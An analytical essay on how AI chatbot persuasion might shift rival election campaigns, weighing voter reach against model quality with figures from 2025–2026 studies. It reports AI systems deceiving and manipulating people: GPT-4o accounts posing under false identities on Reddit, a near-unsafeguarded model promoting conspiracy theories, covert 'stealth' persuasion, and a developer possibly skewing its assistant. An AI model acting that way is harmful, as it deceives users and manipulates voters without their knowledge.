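Reach is the share of voters who talk to a campaign's chatbot. Effect is the average change in opinion among those voters, on a 0–100 scale. The net shift is the average movement towards A across all voters, including the great majority who never talk to either chatbot.

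Suppose campaign B's model moves opinion by 10 points, and campaign A's model, trained with ten times as much compute, moves it by 11.6. The 1.6-point difference matches the Science study's estimate for a tenfold increase in compute.

| Scenario | Campaign A | Campaign B | Net shift towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has the better model | 2% × 11.6 | 2% × 10 | 0.03 points |
| Same model, A reaches twice as many voters | 4% × 10 | 2% × 10 | 0.2 points |
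| A has the better model, B reaches 16% more voters | 2% × 11.6 | 2.32% × 10 | 0 |

Doubling reach helps a campaign about six times as much as having the better model. B can offset the advantage of A's better model by reaching 16% more voters, because 11.6 is 16% more than 10. The 16% figure stays the same even if experiments exaggerate how persuasive chatbots are, as long as they exaggerate both effects by the same proportion.

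These numbers are an illustration rather than a forecast, because the formula makes two assumptions that may not hold. It assumes that effects add up, so that a voter who hears both sides moves by the difference between the two effects, and that both campaigns' audiences are equally easy to persuade.

### When voters hear both sides

Whether the two campaigns' effects add up matters little unless many voters hear from both. If each campaign talked to a random 2% of voters, only one in 50 of the people A reached would also hear from B. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that rival campaigns often compete for the same audiences. The large experiments on AI persuasion mostly give each participant only one side.

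The closest evidence comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In the first of its four experiments, 1,092 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 0–100 scale when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it.

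The people whose belief the model had strengthened then had a second conversation, in which it rebutted the false claims from the first. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. If the effects were additive, a reply that lowered belief by 12.1 points would have left them about 1.5 points above their starting level.

No rival campaign could count on doing so well. The researchers told participants that the first conversation had misled them, and the correction followed immediately and targeted specific false claims. Nobody heard the correction first, so the experiment can't show how much of its success came from coming second. The theories were also unusually easy to rebut, since an AI fact-check rated 91% of them false. A fact-check can't settle a dispute over the minimum wage, which is partly about values.

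A campaign can also try to discredit the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, which ChatGPT tried to talk them out of. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, next to a photo of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. The warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%), and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. Warned participants stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more than those who saw no warning.

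In the example above, a 28% cut would reduce the effect of A's model from 11.6 points to about 8.4, below B's 10. However, the warning worked on people who mostly had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. Voters already know that a campaign's own chatbot is partisan, so telling them may add little. Reaching voters with the warning before they talk to the chatbot also costs money.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a brief general warning about AI persuasion offers some protection. Such a warning could make both campaigns' chatbots less persuasive. If it weakened them by the same proportion, the better model would keep its relative advantage but win fewer supporters.

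### Are both audiences equally persuadable?

In a 2025 Nature study, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for real candidates. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards her, while one supporting Donald Trump moved Harris supporters just over 2 points towards him. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the average shift was about 10 points in similar experiments in Canada and Poland.

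AI can therefore help opposing candidates, as Waldron (2026) emphasises in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, but it may not help them equally. The difference between the two American results is about as large as the gain from ten times the compute. This difference could come from the voters, the candidates or the arguments available to each side. Two campaigns with identical models and equal reach might still get different results.

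The differences between countries are larger still. One chatbot conversation that moves opinion by 10 points gives a campaign as much as five that move it by 2 points each. A campaign may therefore gain more by finding persuadable voters than by upgrading its model.

### Getting voters into a conversation

Participants in persuasion experiments have agreed to take part, usually for money, whereas a campaign must first persuade people to talk to its chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research measures attitude change under "enforced exposure" and leaves aside whether people consider AI outreach legitimate.

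Getting people to discuss politics with an AI is difficult even when they are offered money. Researchers at Yale ran Facebook ads offering people a dollar to do it. The ads reached 8,000 people, and 73 of them (0.9%) exchanged at least two rounds of messages, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in Science.

Reach also varies far more than persuasiveness. According to the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but highly persuasive messages rarely outperform average ones by that much. Typical arguments with a huge audience therefore tend to have more impact than excellent arguments with an ordinary one.

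This supports the formula's emphasis on reach, but the essay is about digital content in general. Two well-funded campaigns in the same race may differ much less in reach than a viral video and an average post do. Scrolling past an ad also exposes a voter to much less persuasion than a nine-minute conversation does.

### The field experiment

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people without first getting them to agree to a political conversation. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second and third used an unmodified chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive conversation.

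Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the three groups were about the same size, the 0.034 effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. His results fit that conclusion, but they don't show that stealth persuasion is weak whenever a chatbot attempts it. If people rarely brought up the policy, the chatbot had few chances to argue about it. More frequent or less subtle attempts might have had a larger effect, although users might also have noticed them.

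The result also matters for anyone who controls a popular chatbot and so already has an audience. If 40% of voters used an assistant that moved them by 1 percentage point, the overall shift would be 0.4 points. A campaign would get about the same shift from open conversations that moved 2% of voters by 21 points each. Unlike an ordinary campaign, a developer could alter the assistant its opponents' supporters use.

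Outside the laboratory, AI has done well at persuading people who actively look for opposing arguments. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts reached about the 98th percentile of human users, whereas the same model had reached only about the 78th in an OpenAI test in which contractors rated written arguments. But the Reddit accounts also used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. A campaign that copied this would risk a scandal, and few undecided voters post their opinions online for strangers to refute.

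### What a persuaded voter costs

Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people. Simon (2026) reports the estimate in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*; it comes from a separate paper, not the group's comparison of seven frontier models.

On these figures, a campaign that spent $1 million would persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters with AI, compared with 10,000 by traditional methods. A campaign without AI could therefore match a rival that used it by spending 1.3 to 2.1 times as much.

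If both campaigns use AI at the same cost per persuaded voter, a campaign with twice the money persuades twice as many people. In practice, the extra money probably buys less, because campaigns can start with the voters who are easiest to reach, and each further conversation then costs more. If returns do diminish as campaigns reach more voters, nobody has measured how quickly this happens for AI conversations.

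### What campaigns did in the 2026 midterms

Some American campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 midterm elections. The chatbots worked from campaign-approved material and could hold thousands of conversations a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Some only asked voters what they cared about, while others also tried to change their minds.

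The technology wasn't limited to favourites with large budgets. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running an uphill race in heavily Republican West Virginia, used it despite telling CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI". In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting business said AI would be revolutionary, while others thought political texts were a limited and annoying tool that AI would not improve.

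The available response figures are low. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign's chatbot got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted every voter once would fall short of the 2% reach in the example above, and 0.17% to 0.34% of voters would stay for an hour or more.

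Tadepalli also infers from the election results that AI persuasion had little effect. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because many other things affect elections and polling errors, and no one knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. Even if the ads failed, that would be little evidence about chatbots, which persuade through conversation.

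### The case for parity

Rivals could end up with similar persuasive effects per voter because strong models are widely available. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The gap may be different for persuasion, but a campaign limited to free models probably isn't years behind its rival.

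If campaigns spend most of their money on finding willing voters, even a large fall in the price of running a model would save them little. It would still help a small campaign that couldn't otherwise afford a frontier model. But once both campaigns have a capable chatbot, cheaper computation gives neither much of an advantage.

A poorer campaign also has much more to gain from adopting AI than from upgrading it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points in text conversations, and that AI moved it 8.2 points more than they did. Even people selected through a persuasion tournament moved opinion 5.6 points less than AI. Replacing untrained volunteers with a chatbot could therefore add about five times as many points per conversation as a tenfold increase in compute.

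A campaign with access to the same AI models as its rival could still fall behind if it refuses to use them. Chen and colleagues found that language models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, so a campaign relying on ads could be at a disadvantage even if it reached just as many people.

### The case against parity

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests now decided by human skill "could instead hinge on access to the most powerful AI systems". Their experiments show why a campaign with AI might beat one with only human persuaders. But the warning depends on how much a campaign with the strongest AI gains over a rival with a slightly weaker one, which the experiments don't measure.

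The most persuasive AI may not be the largest model, though. A wealthy campaign could pay for private post-training or build its own reward model. If its chatbot matched the Science study's estimate for the best combination of methods (15.9 points), a rival using the average combination (9.4 points) would need to reach 69% more voters to match it, rather than 16%.

Once researchers publish the best prompt, every campaign can use it at almost no cost. A privately built reward model or collection of voter conversations is easier to keep secret, and the advantage it gives could grow if each election provides more data for the next. No public experiment has measured how large this advantage becomes or how long it lasts.

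Provider rules could also give one campaign an edge over another. A ban on political campaigning, like Anthropic's in 2024, could keep a campaign that obeys it from using the most persuasive model. A less scrupulous rival might use that model anyway, or run an open-weight model that no company supervises.

Accuracy rules could also affect rival campaigns unevenly. When Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect against them stayed about the same, at 11.0 points. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. A campaign with an honest case would lose little under accuracy rules, but one that depended on falsehoods would have a strong reason to choose a model without such rules.

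Even a small advantage can matter in a close election. Suppose, generously, that a net shift of 0.03 opinion points meant that three more people in every 10,000 supported A. In an electorate of one million, that would be about 300 people, and if all of them had switched from B, the margin would change by about 600 votes. With a reach of 0.2% instead of 2%, the change would be about 60 votes. However, opinion points don't translate directly into votes, and much of the effect would fade before election day if the conversations took place a month earlier.
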